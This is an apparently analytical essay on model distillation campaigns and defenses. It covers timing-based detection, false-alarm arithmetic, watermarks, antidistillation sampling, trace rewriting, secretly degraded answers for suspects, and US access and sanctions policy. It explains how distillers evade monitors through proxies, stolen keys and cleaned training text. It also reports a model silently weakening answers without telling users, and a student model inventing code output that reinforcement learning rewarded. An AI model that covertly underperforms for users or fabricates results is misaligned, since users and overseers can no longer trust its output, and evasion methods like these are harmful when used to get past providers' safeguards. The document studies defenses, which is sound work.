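Timing is harder to disguise than a name or an address. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, uses only the times at which each request arrives and its answer ends. Suppose that eight copies of a program share 40 accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the answer, and then sends the next one from another account. Individual accounts switch between busy and idle, but the total number of requests in progress stays close to eight. Khilar measures this with the ratio

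R = Var(N) / Σᵢ Var(Xᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the number of requests that account i has in progress at a given moment, N is the total for all the accounts, and Var is the variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates. If the accounts belong to unrelated people, their fluctuations are independent and R is about 1. If the eight programs never pause, N is always eight, so R is zero. Real programs pause briefly between requests, which makes R somewhat larger.

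Providers can use the same records to estimate the size of the operation. If a group of accounts sends two requests per second, and each program takes four seconds to get an answer and send its next request, about eight programs must be running at once.

Khilar started with a fifth of a campaign's accounts and used timing to rank the service's other accounts by how likely they were to belong to the campaign. For several kinds of campaign, after 20 minutes the method ranked a random campaign account above a random unrelated one 92% to 100% of the time. The tests included traffic from a commercial AI service with up to 3,069 accounts. Khilar also searched that traffic for hidden campaigns without starting from any known accounts, but the search failed. Some ways of organizing a campaign also leave no trace in the timing.

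Timing is therefore most useful once another method has identified a few accounts. The group monitor in Khilar's earlier paper could do this. When one version raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

These timing tests cannot distinguish a distillation campaign from a company that spreads its own work over several accounts because, as Khilar notes, timing shows that accounts share machinery but not why they share it.

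### False alarms

Distillers are rare among a large provider's customers, so even an accurate detector may flag mostly honest people. If a fraction d of accounts belong to distillers, and the detector flags a fraction s of those and a fraction f of honest accounts, then the honest share of all flagged accounts is

(1 − d)f / [(1 − d)f + ds]

As an illustration, take a provider with 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to distillers, and a detector that catches 90% of them.

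| False-positive rate | Distillers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,500 | 99,950 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 4,500 | 9,995 | 69% |
| 0.01% | 4,500 | about 1,000 | 18% |

Anthropic claims that its safeguards against distillation have a false-positive rate of less than 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted. If it applies to individual requests and the errors are independent, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests could have up to a 63% chance of triggering a false alarm, though that would not necessarily lead to a ban.

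A second, independent check greatly reduces the share of honest customers among flagged accounts. Suppose the provider also examines payment records, and this check flags 90% of the distillers and 1% of the honest customers that the first check flagged. In the middle row of the table, about 4,050 distillers' accounts and 100 honest ones would be flagged by both checks, so about 2% of those accounts would be honest.

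However, the two checks may wrongly flag the same customers. A company comparing AI models may send thousands of similar questions from several accounts and pay for them with one card. In Khilar's tests, groups that ran a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts triggered one monitor in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as distillers did.

Better software can't always distinguish distillation from honest use. Khilar shows that if an honest group behaves exactly like a distillation campaign in a fraction π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a fraction α of weeks, no monitor can catch the campaign more than α/π of the time. For example, if π is 10% and α is 1%, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. To do better, the provider needs information that distinguishes the honest group from the campaign, such as a verified identity.

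KultureGeek reports that since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive, but honest customers may also pay when the filters block their requests by mistake.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that the company's new methods, which include changes to how Claude handles its reasoning, have cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes, so undetected campaigns would make the reduction look larger than it is. The figure also doesn't show whether the distillers gave up or moved to another provider, though the report that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggests that some moved.

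### Traces in the finished student

If a provider doesn't notice someone harvesting its model's outputs, it can still look for evidence in the model trained on them. A watermark is the most promising kind of evidence because the provider can calculate the chance of a false match.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a widely studied method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses each token, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the software makes the green ones slightly more likely. The division depends on the preceding text, so readers notice nothing. To test a passage of T tokens, the provider counts the green ones, G, and calculates

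z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. If half of it is green and 560 of 1,000 tokens in a passage are green, z is about 3.8. Text without the watermark would produce a score that high less than once in 10,000 tests.

A student trained on watermarked answers can learn a faint preference for the same green tokens. If the student chose them 51% of the time instead of the 50% expected by chance, 1,000 tokens would give almost no evidence of this, but 40,000 would be expected to give a z-score of 4. The provider can easily generate that much text from an open-weight model, though it has to avoid counting repeated phrases as separate evidence. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found that, with access to the student's weights, they could detect watermarked training text even when it made up only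 5% of the total, with less than a one in 100,000 chance of a false match.

A determined distiller may be able to remove the watermark. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that inherited watermarks can be eliminated either by changing the training text or by correcting the trained student model's output. One of the paper's methods preserved what the student had learned. A watermark also can't show whether a company harvested the text, bought it from a reseller or copied it from the public web.

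Without a watermark, a provider can look for habits of style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five models had written an answer, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Identifying a student's teacher is harder, because the student mixes its teacher's habits with those from its other training. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues attempted this in *Who Taught You That?* (2025). Shared phrases did not reliably identify the teacher, but patterns of grammar, such as the order of nouns and adjectives, were more informative. The test used a fixed list of possible teachers, so it could not identify any other teacher.

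Other tests check whether one model descends from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compared the outputs of more than 600 models and identified 80% to 90% of those derived from a given original. Between 5% and 10% of its positive findings were wrong. However, it looked for modified versions of the original, which share its weights. A student distilled from Claude starts from different weights, so it should be harder to identify, and these error rates don't apply to it.

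### Tying a campaign to a company

To accuse a company of distillation, a provider has to show that the accounts belong together, that someone at the company controlled them, and that this person was acting on the company's behalf. Shared payment details may be enough to connect the accounts. Network addresses, or information the software sends with each request, may then link them to the company. The content of the requests can also help, as when MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

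An error at any step can undermine the accusation. If a provider were 95% sure of each of three steps, given that the earlier ones were correct, it would be about 86% sure of all three. Shared proxy services make the second step especially difficult, while the size and coordination of a large campaign make the third easier.

Anthropic relied on such network and request data when it attributed the February 2026 campaigns "with high confidence", but it didn't define the phrase or give a probability. In US intelligence reports, a high-confidence judgement is based on good information but can still be wrong.

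In some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Their findings are the strongest evidence if they reached their conclusions independently. If Anthropic first sent them a list of suspicious accounts and they then found those accounts on their own services, they would have confirmed that the same operators were active there, but not necessarily who the operators worked for.

Outsiders would need the account records to repeat the analysis, but publishing them could expose customers' private information and help distillers avoid detection. These are good reasons to keep the records private, but doing so also makes a mistaken accusation harder to discover. An independent auditor could examine the records under a confidentiality agreement, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published such an audit of its attributions.

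### Sharing what each provider sees

Distillers use several providers, and each provider sees only its own part of a campaign. Zhipu allegedly collected cyber skills by taking answers from another American company's model and having Claude grade them. Anthropic could see the grading requests, but the other company had the records of the harvesting. The agencies also report that campaigns automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks them.

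OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter. Anthropic says it also shares technical indicators with cloud companies and the authorities. According to Help Net Security, the agencies recommend sharing network addresses, domain names, the intermediary services involved, request volumes and timing patterns. ASIS International reports that the White House plans to give American companies information about foreign campaigns and help them coordinate.

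The legal basis for this cooperation is unclear. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies' advisory calls for sharing between competitors but doesn't specify who would organize it or what legal protection the companies would need.

Competition law could hinder cooperation between providers, because American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a list of network addresses used by fraudulent accounts seems unlikely to cause legal trouble. Sharing what particular customers buy and pay would be riskier, because companies could use that information to coordinate prices. A joint decision to refuse a customer could look like a boycott.

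In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to violate competition law. Information about stolen payment cards and hijacked accounts fits that category fairly well. The statement less clearly covers information about a customer who paid for every answer and broke only the terms of service.

Sharing lists of flagged companies can also spread one provider's mistakes to the others. If Anthropic wrongly flags a company that compares AI models, and OpenAI and Google act on its list without checking, the company could lose access to all three services even though only Anthropic looked at its requests.

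## Changing the model's answers to make them less useful for training

A provider can change the model's answers instead of blocking a suspected distiller. Hiding or summarizing the reasoning affects every customer, so it works even if the provider can't tell who is distilling. The provider could also alter the wording so that a model trained on the answers learns less, or quietly give suspects worse answers. In experiments, altered wording weakens the trained model at first, but reinforcement learning can repair much of the damage. Changes strong enough to do lasting damage also make the provider's model worse for honest customers.

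### Hiding and summarizing the reasoning

A summary of a reasoning trace keeps the main steps but drops most of the false starts, checks and corrections that a student model could learn from. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both give customers summaries. Many providers have also restricted access to token probabilities, which the original form of distillation requires.

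By September 2026, Anthropic had reported several measures of this kind. Claude now summarizes its internal reasoning before it responds, and the full reasoning is encrypted. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from altering the parts of a conversation that come before Claude's reasoning. The company uses these measures alongside its classifiers for extraction attempts. In October, it called the whole system "roughly as robust" as its safeguards against helping to build bioweapons, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic has not published a test that would let outsiders check the comparison.

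Libon and colleagues describe another measure, which was revealed by a leak of Claude Code's source code. In some sessions, Anthropic's servers silently added definitions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions, presumably to spoil the transcripts as training material.

Researchers have nonetheless recovered or approximated hidden reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, a small student model gained about as much from the approximations as from full reasoning traces.

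Hiding or condensing a reasoning trace also keeps valuable information from honest customers, as *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) points out. Someone who gets a wrong answer may want to find the step where the model went wrong, and a summary may leave that step out. Researchers who study whether a model's reasoning matches its actions are affected even more, because they can't tell whether an odd step came from the model's reasoning or from the summary.

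### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to show customers a model's full reasoning while making it bad training material. A model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, and the method shifts the teacher towards those that would harm a student model trained on them.

The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will use, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. Let θ be the proxy's parameters and ℓ(θ) its error on some task, such as a set of mathematics problems. If one small training step on the token v would change the parameters to θᵥ, the harm that this token does is

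Δ(v) = ℓ(θᵥ) − ℓ(θ)

A positive value means that learning from the token makes the proxy worse. The teacher then chooses its next token with probability

P(v) = (1/Z) exp(log q(v)/τ + λΔ(v))

where q(v) is the probability the teacher would normally give the token, τ is the temperature (a setting that makes the choice more or less random), and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The provider sets λ, the strength of the poisoning. At zero the teacher writes normally.

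Suppose the teacher would choose "so" 60% of the time and "then" 40%, with τ equal to 1. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 1 for "then", the weight of "then" grows by a factor of about 2.7, and the teacher now chooses it 64% of the time. Either word reads naturally to a customer, but the small shifts add up over thousands of tokens.

Calculating Δ directly would take a separate training step and test for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a word. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They calculate once the direction g in which a change in the proxy's parameters increases its error fastest, and save a second copy of the proxy moved a tiny distance ε in that direction. The harm is then approximately proportional to

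[log p(v | θ + εg) − log p(v | θ)] / ε

where p is the probability that each copy gives to the token. If the worsened copy likes a token more than the original does, training on that token pushes the proxy towards the worsened copy. This requires only two runs of a small model for each token.

In the main test, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was a Llama model of similar size. The poisoning worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families. Training on the teacher's traces left the student worse than before, while the teacher could still solve 70% of the problems. Making the teacher's choices more random could have the same effect on the student, but only after the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

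A provider chooses the task that defines ℓ, so it could in principle use poisoning to target a particular skill. Savani and colleagues tested only mathematics, so it is unclear whether this would work for other skills, such as finding software flaws. Even if it did, the poisoned student would be less capable but no more likely to refuse a request.

Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, repeated the experiment with 5,231 grade-school mathematics problems. In the settings that left the teacher reasonably accurate, a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy came with a drop of about 40% in the student's. But in the original evaluation, the distiller was assumed to ask each question once and train on the unedited answers. Cleaning up the text before training made the student significantly more accurate. The researchers warn that a defence tested only against a passive distiller can give companies and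 regulators false assurance, and may discourage work on better defences.

### Rewriting the traces

A provider can also let the model reason normally, then rewrite the reasoning trace before the customer sees it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests several ways of doing this. The most effective one reduced the student model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten choices per question, to about 10%, which is what random guessing would give. Swapping individual tokens had much less effect. The researchers think this may be because they changed only 30 tokens per trace, whereas a related method changed more than 100 on average.

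*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* starts from the observation that a reasoning trace can be clear to a person and still be poor training material. Its method, PART, changes the form of the traces a student model learns from while trying to keep all the information a reader needs.

Later methods are designed to make the changes less disruptive for readers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential passages, so that the trace stays coherent and a distiller is less likely to notice. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers have measured the harm to customers too narrowly, because a poisoned model can still reach the right answer through reasoning that nobody can follow. If so, customers would lose more than the 70% accuracy in the antidistillation sampling experiment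 suggests.

### What reinforcement learning repairs

These evaluations mostly measure the student model right after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, tested whether the damage lasts through the reinforcement learning that usually follows.

They first compared the two kinds of training on eight base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model the same mathematics questions for distillation and reinforcement learning. For distillation, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote one solution to each question, except for the smallest student, whose solutions came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Because their computing power was limited, the researchers could use both methods in sequence only on the five smallest models. The table gives those models' average percentage scores on three mathematics tests (GSM8K,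 Minerva Math and MATH500).

| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation for seven of the eight models. The exception was a Qwen mathematics model that tended to write Python code and then make up the code's output. Distillation eliminated this behavior, but reinforcement learning strengthened it because the made-up output was often right.

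Combining distillation with reinforcement learning worked best, but it beat reinforcement learning alone by only about six or seven points for Llama and Gemma and by no more than 1.3 for Qwen. In DeepSeek's own comparison, distillation did far better than reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples and a much stronger teacher, while the Oxford study had roughly 8,000 questions. The Oxford study therefore probably understates how much a large distillation campaign gains and how much a good defence could take away.

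The researchers then used antidistillation sampling to poison the traces for the smallest Qwen student, whose teacher was the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The low, mild and high settings cut the teacher's own performance on the training questions by 10%, 30% and 86%.

| What the student learned from | Score after distillation | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3 | 40.3 |
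| Normal traces | 38.0 | 40.6 |
| Low poisoning (teacher down 10%) | 34.9 | 40.8 |
| Mild poisoning (teacher down 30%) | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| High poisoning (teacher down 86%) | 13.1 | 34.3 |

Mild poisoning lowered the student's score by more than seven points immediately after distillation, but the students with low and mild poisoning had caught up completely after reinforcement learning.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs only occasional successes to build on. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation on normal traces is especially good at raising the chance that a student solves a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose a student would solve a certain problem once in 20 tries after training on normal traces, but only once in 50 after training on poisoned ones. Its accuracy would fall by more than half, but its chance of at least one success in 128 tries would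 fall only from 99.9% to about 92%.

With high poisoning, the student model finished six points behind. Javaheri and colleagues attribute this to the student having a very bad teacher. The teacher had lost 86% of its performance, and no provider could sell a model that degraded.

However, the experiment is weak because normal distillation added only 0.3 points to the 40.3% this student reached with reinforcement learning alone, so the poison had almost no benefit to remove. The result shows that low and mild poisoning did this student no lasting harm, but not that a distiller would get the full benefit of the teacher despite the poison.

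A second experiment, reported in the paper's appendix, is more informative because distillation helped the student more. The student was Llama-3.2-3B and the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After reinforcement learning, the student scored 27.9% with normal traces, 24.3% without distillation, 22.3% with low poisoning and 21.4% with mild poisoning. A distiller would therefore have done better not to use the poisoned traces. The claim in the paper's title that the defences break "easily" is too strong for antidistillation sampling, and the researchers accept that the method can sometimes work.

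The researchers still doubt that anyone would deploy it. Weaker settings did not harm the Llama student even before reinforcement learning, so the provider had to give up about 10% of the teacher's performance to get any protection. Customers who can choose among several similar models would probably not accept that. The researchers also suggest that the Llama student may have done worse because its teacher had become worse, though the reason matters little to a provider that only wants to weaken the student.

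Both poisoning experiments used students of 3 billion parameters or fewer, while the models in the real dispute are hundreds of times larger. A bigger student might recover more easily because it starts out more capable. The tests also covered only mathematics. The damage might last longer in legal writing or biology, where no program can check the student's attempts. Javaheri and colleagues expect similar results for programming agents, but they didn't test any.

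### Worse answers for suspects

The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends changing the answers given to particular accounts. MeriTalk lists this as one of three steps the agencies want American companies to take immediately. According to Help Net Security, a provider that suspects distillation can vary its responses, limit the depth of reasoning, reach correct answers by different routes or make the style inconsistent. It can also send the suspect's requests to a less capable model without saying so. Once it confirms malicious distillation, it can alter the answers themselves, again without notice.

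Changing the style of an answer, or giving a different but correct solution, does little harm to a wrongly suspected customer. It may not do a distiller much harm either, since a varied set of correct solutions is still good training material. Answering with a weaker model takes more away from both, but the effect on the student model is still uncertain because a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student.

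The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs, though they acknowledge that stronger protection can make the model less accurate. The usual guarantee of differential privacy limits what an output reveals about any one person's data. A model's skill at programming doesn't depend on any single record, so that guarantee wouldn't protect it.

The agencies want providers to keep these changes secret because, as SecureWorld explains, a distiller who learned of them could work around them. But providers sometimes mistake ordinary customers for distillers, and secrecy makes those mistakes harder to correct. A customer who is wrongly banned knows it and can appeal, but one who is silently given a weaker model may pay full price for months and blame the poor results on their own questions. SecureWorld adds that, now that the advice is public, any heavy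 user may reasonably wonder whether it is being applied to them.

The advisory says providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's responses. That protects the evaluators a provider knows about, but not those who test the model through ordinary accounts to see what ordinary customers get. Their thousands of similar questions look much like a distillation campaign.

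### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic briefly adopted covert weakening of this kind in June 2026, though for a different purpose. According to Fable 5's system card, the company would limit Claude's effectiveness without telling the user when a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. The methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activations. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with the model's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, which openly passed the user to a less powerful model.

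Critics objected to the secrecy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes Nathan Lambert, who wrote that a model that gets less intelligent "without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Others feared that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities or use it for public-interest research. Anthropic backed down the day after the launch, telling Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff", according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. It kept the restriction but now tells users when it applies.

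Punto Informatico's *Fable 5 peggiorava le risposte senza avvisare, Anthropic si scusa* describes Fable 5's hidden safeguard, which weakened answers without telling users, as a defence against distillation. But according to the system card, suspected distillation was handled separately, and those requests would visibly go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The episode is still the best public example of how customers react to secretly weakened answers.

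It also shows that mistakes are easier to catch when a safeguard is visible. A writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and saw the model switch to Opus 4.8, so the error was obvious. The same question soon got a normal answer. If the safeguard had been hidden, the writer would have received a slightly worse explanation of protein and probably not noticed.

Even visible restrictions complicate testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge. Across independent tests, it ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but much lower when testers counted refusals as failures. Because the refusals were visible, testers could choose how to count them. If Anthropic had silently weakened the answers instead, testers would have published a single misleading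 score.

### The case for altering answers

Supporters of antidistillation sampling can argue that it would give customers more information than they get now. Savani and colleagues note that the threat of distillation already gives providers a reason to hide probabilities and summarize reasoning. A reasoning trace that customers can read but competitors can't easily learn from would be better than no trace. This is a good argument if the trace remains readable and accurate, which researchers are still trying to achieve in the later papers.

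A defence may also be worth having even if a determined company can get past it. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that summaries can prevent distillation, but they accept that summaries force a distiller to do extra work and help keep passwords and other sensitive information from leaking. However, they consider the extra work small compared with the reinforcement learning that follows.

According to Punto Informatico, Anthropic defended its hidden Fable safeguard by saying that invisible measures were quicker to deploy and produced fewer false positives. The claim about false positives is hard to check, because customers affected by mistake can't tell and so can't report it. The company also pointed to its terms of service, but that defense applies only to complaints from distillers, not to those from customers mistaken for distillers.

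The Frontier Model Forum bases its argument on safety, because a student model may lack its teacher's safeguards. If a copied model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, giving everyone else shorter explanations may be justified. This argument is strongest for dangerous subjects and much weaker for ordinary mathematics or programming, where nearly all customers who want a full explanation have a harmless use for it.

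Javaheri and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think removing useful information from answers is generally impractical, since a mathematician and a distiller may ask for the same proof and both need every step. But they consider restrictions in a particular field a sensible tradeoff, citing the cybersecurity limits that reportedly led Zhipu to give up on Fable 5.

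## Access restrictions on Chinese-controlled companies

A provider can refuse to serve suspected distillers at all, instead of giving them worse answers. OpenAI blocks users in China, and Anthropic also bars Chinese-owned companies in other countries. These rules are company terms, not laws. By early December 2026 the US government had condemned unauthorized distillation and threatened sanctions, but it does not seem to have punished any developer for it. Chinese users also get around the companies' rules through a large resale market, so the rules make harvesting slower and more expensive but don't stop it.

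### How providers restrict access

The simplest restriction is by country. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API requests from China and other unsupported countries. This stops people who connect openly from China, but it depends on where a request appears to come from. Most of the accounts that Moonshot allegedly used to reach Claude appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

A country block also misses Chinese companies that actually operate abroad. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that helped their parent companies get around controls and obtain American technology. Anthropic closed this gap in its terms on 4 September 2025. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) calls the change the first public move by a major American AI company to exclude customers because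 of who owns them.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organization whose ownership puts it under control from a place where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, wherever the organization operates. This "includes" organizations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such places. A smaller stake might also exclude a customer if it brings control.

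Suppose a company based in Hangzhou owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which in turn owns 70% of a software company in Malaysia. Local investors own the rest. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Hangzhou company an indirect share of 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, which is below the threshold. Another method, which the US Treasury uses in its sanctions rules, treats a majority owner as controlling the whole of the company below it. The Hangzhou company then counts as holding the full 70%, which is above the threshold.

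Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify a method, but the Malaysian company would probably be excluded either way. The Hangzhou company effectively controls it, because it can choose the holding company's directors, who can outvote the Malaysian company's other shareholders. If the Hangzhou company cut its stake in the holding company to 40%, exclusion would depend on whether it had another means of control, such as shares with extra votes.

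The test only works if the provider knows who owns the customer. A new customer's registration shows the Malaysian company's name but not its indirect owners, and many countries don't publish who those owners are.

Identity checks are meant to catch accounts opened under fake identities. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans users who fail the check. It has also tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which distillers had exploited most often. A check can confirm that a real person opened the account, but not whom that person works for. It also doesn't help when somebody steals a verified customer's API key, the code that lets software use an account.

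Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud company such as Google, which holds the customer's registration and payment records. Anthropic's *Vertex Commercial Terms* (2024), which cover Claude on Google's cloud, limited use to supported countries, so a Chinese company's office in Singapore could comply. The 2025 ownership rule also applies to customers of outside clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

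Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the region policy part of the contract and apply it to the customer's own users. A Singaporean company that built a chatbot on Claude and offered it in China would therefore breach the contract. Enforcement also depends on the cloud companies, because proxy services spread their traffic across several clouds as well as Anthropic's own service.

### What the US government has done

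The table shows the legal force of each measure in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Country blocks, ownership rule, identity checks | Let a provider refuse or close accounts | Company terms, in force |
| White House memo NSTM-4 (April 2026) | Promises information sharing and help with defences | Executive policy |
| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory (September 2026) | Recommends ways to detect and hinder distillation | Guidance |
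| Commerce Department rule on remote access to chips (November 2026) | Restricts renting advanced American chips through data centres abroad | Regulation, issued as an interim rule |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Would identify distillers publicly and authorize sanctions | Proposed; approved by a House committee |
| Bills on information sharing and federal guidance | Would help companies defend themselves | Proposed |
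| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts | Would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Proposed; congressional leaders want them in the annual defence bill |
| Sanctions or export blacklisting for distillation | Would punish particular developers | Threatened; no known case |

In the White House memo, Michael Kratsios accused mainly Chinese actors of industrial-scale distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the memo commits the administration to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. These commitments impose no obligations on Chinese developers.

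In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) considers these steps reasonable but too weak, and compares them to the measures that failed to stop two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue with their host governments and sent Beijing a formal protest. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

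In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that the memorandum also ordered the protection of American models from Chinese distillation.

Congress has held hearings and drafted bills. OpenAI and Anthropic executives told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they had detected distillation from China, according to ASIS International. On 22 April the committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to none, as IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* records. (IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank.)

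The act would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign developers that had extracted capabilities from American models and the operators of the fraudulent accounts. It would also have to document any help from foreign governments. The government would report to Congress 30 days later, provide annual updates for three years, and publish a list of those responsible. Officials from several departments would vote on whether to add them and their majority-owned affiliates to the Commerce Department's Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

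Just Security defends this discretion because the president could offer to hold off on sanctions if a company stopped harvesting and made verifiable commitments. It also expects the reports to examine how much each developer relies on distillation, which remains unclear from public evidence. Such findings would be useful even without sanctions, provided the government published enough of its reasoning for others to check.

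The act had apparently made little further progress by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Supporters could try to attach it to the annual defence bill. By early December, congressional leaders had approved China measures for that bill, including three on chips, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland). If the distillation act doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

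Two other proposals concern defence. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group introduced a bill in October under which NIST would produce federal guidance on distillation. *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides) describes another bill, which would allow AI companies to share more information about security threats and coordinate their responses. This could reduce the doubt about competition law that makes providers reluctant to cooperate.

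In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Entity List designations as well as sanctions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not listed any company over distillation by mid-October. On 23 November, the Commerce Department listed Southeast Asian companies over chips, not distillation.

Adding a developer to the Entity List would not necessarily stop it from harvesting model outputs. SenseTime and Zhipu were already listed for other reasons, and Anthropic says both later trained on Claude's answers. A listed developer would mainly lose access to chips and business partners. An asset freeze would go much further, affecting payments, hosting and licences. It could also harm American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and Just Security cites this risk as a reason to phase in any sanctions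 carefully.

The dispute has also become part of wider talks between the two governments. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters investigation, called distillation a source of friction before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, where Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to meet. Neither government seems to have announced an agreement on distillation since then, and China does not seem to have carried out the countermeasures it threatened in September.

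### The market for access and transcripts

Anthropic says Chinese developers generally reach Claude through proxy services. These services open thousands of accounts under false identities, pay with fake or stolen cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it with another.

Developers are only some of the relays' customers. Anthropic examined one relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic also found about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity that it linked to institutions in adversarial states. Most were ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says such institutions routinely get round its access rules.

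Some services also save their users' conversations and sell them as training data. Suppose a service spends $100 on access to Claude, charges its users $80, and sells the transcripts to three developers for $10 each. It loses $20 on the access but makes $10 overall, and it can keep selling the same transcripts. The users may not know that the service is saving their conversations.

SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of this kind, which third-party applications and routing services had logged. Account checks can't catch a developer that buys transcripts and never opens an account. But a buyer has less control than a developer that collects its own transcripts. It can't choose the questions, competitors may have the same answers, and a dishonest seller could pass off a cheaper model's text as Claude's. The transcripts are still useful because they show real people working on real problems,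 and good tasks of that sort are hard to invent.

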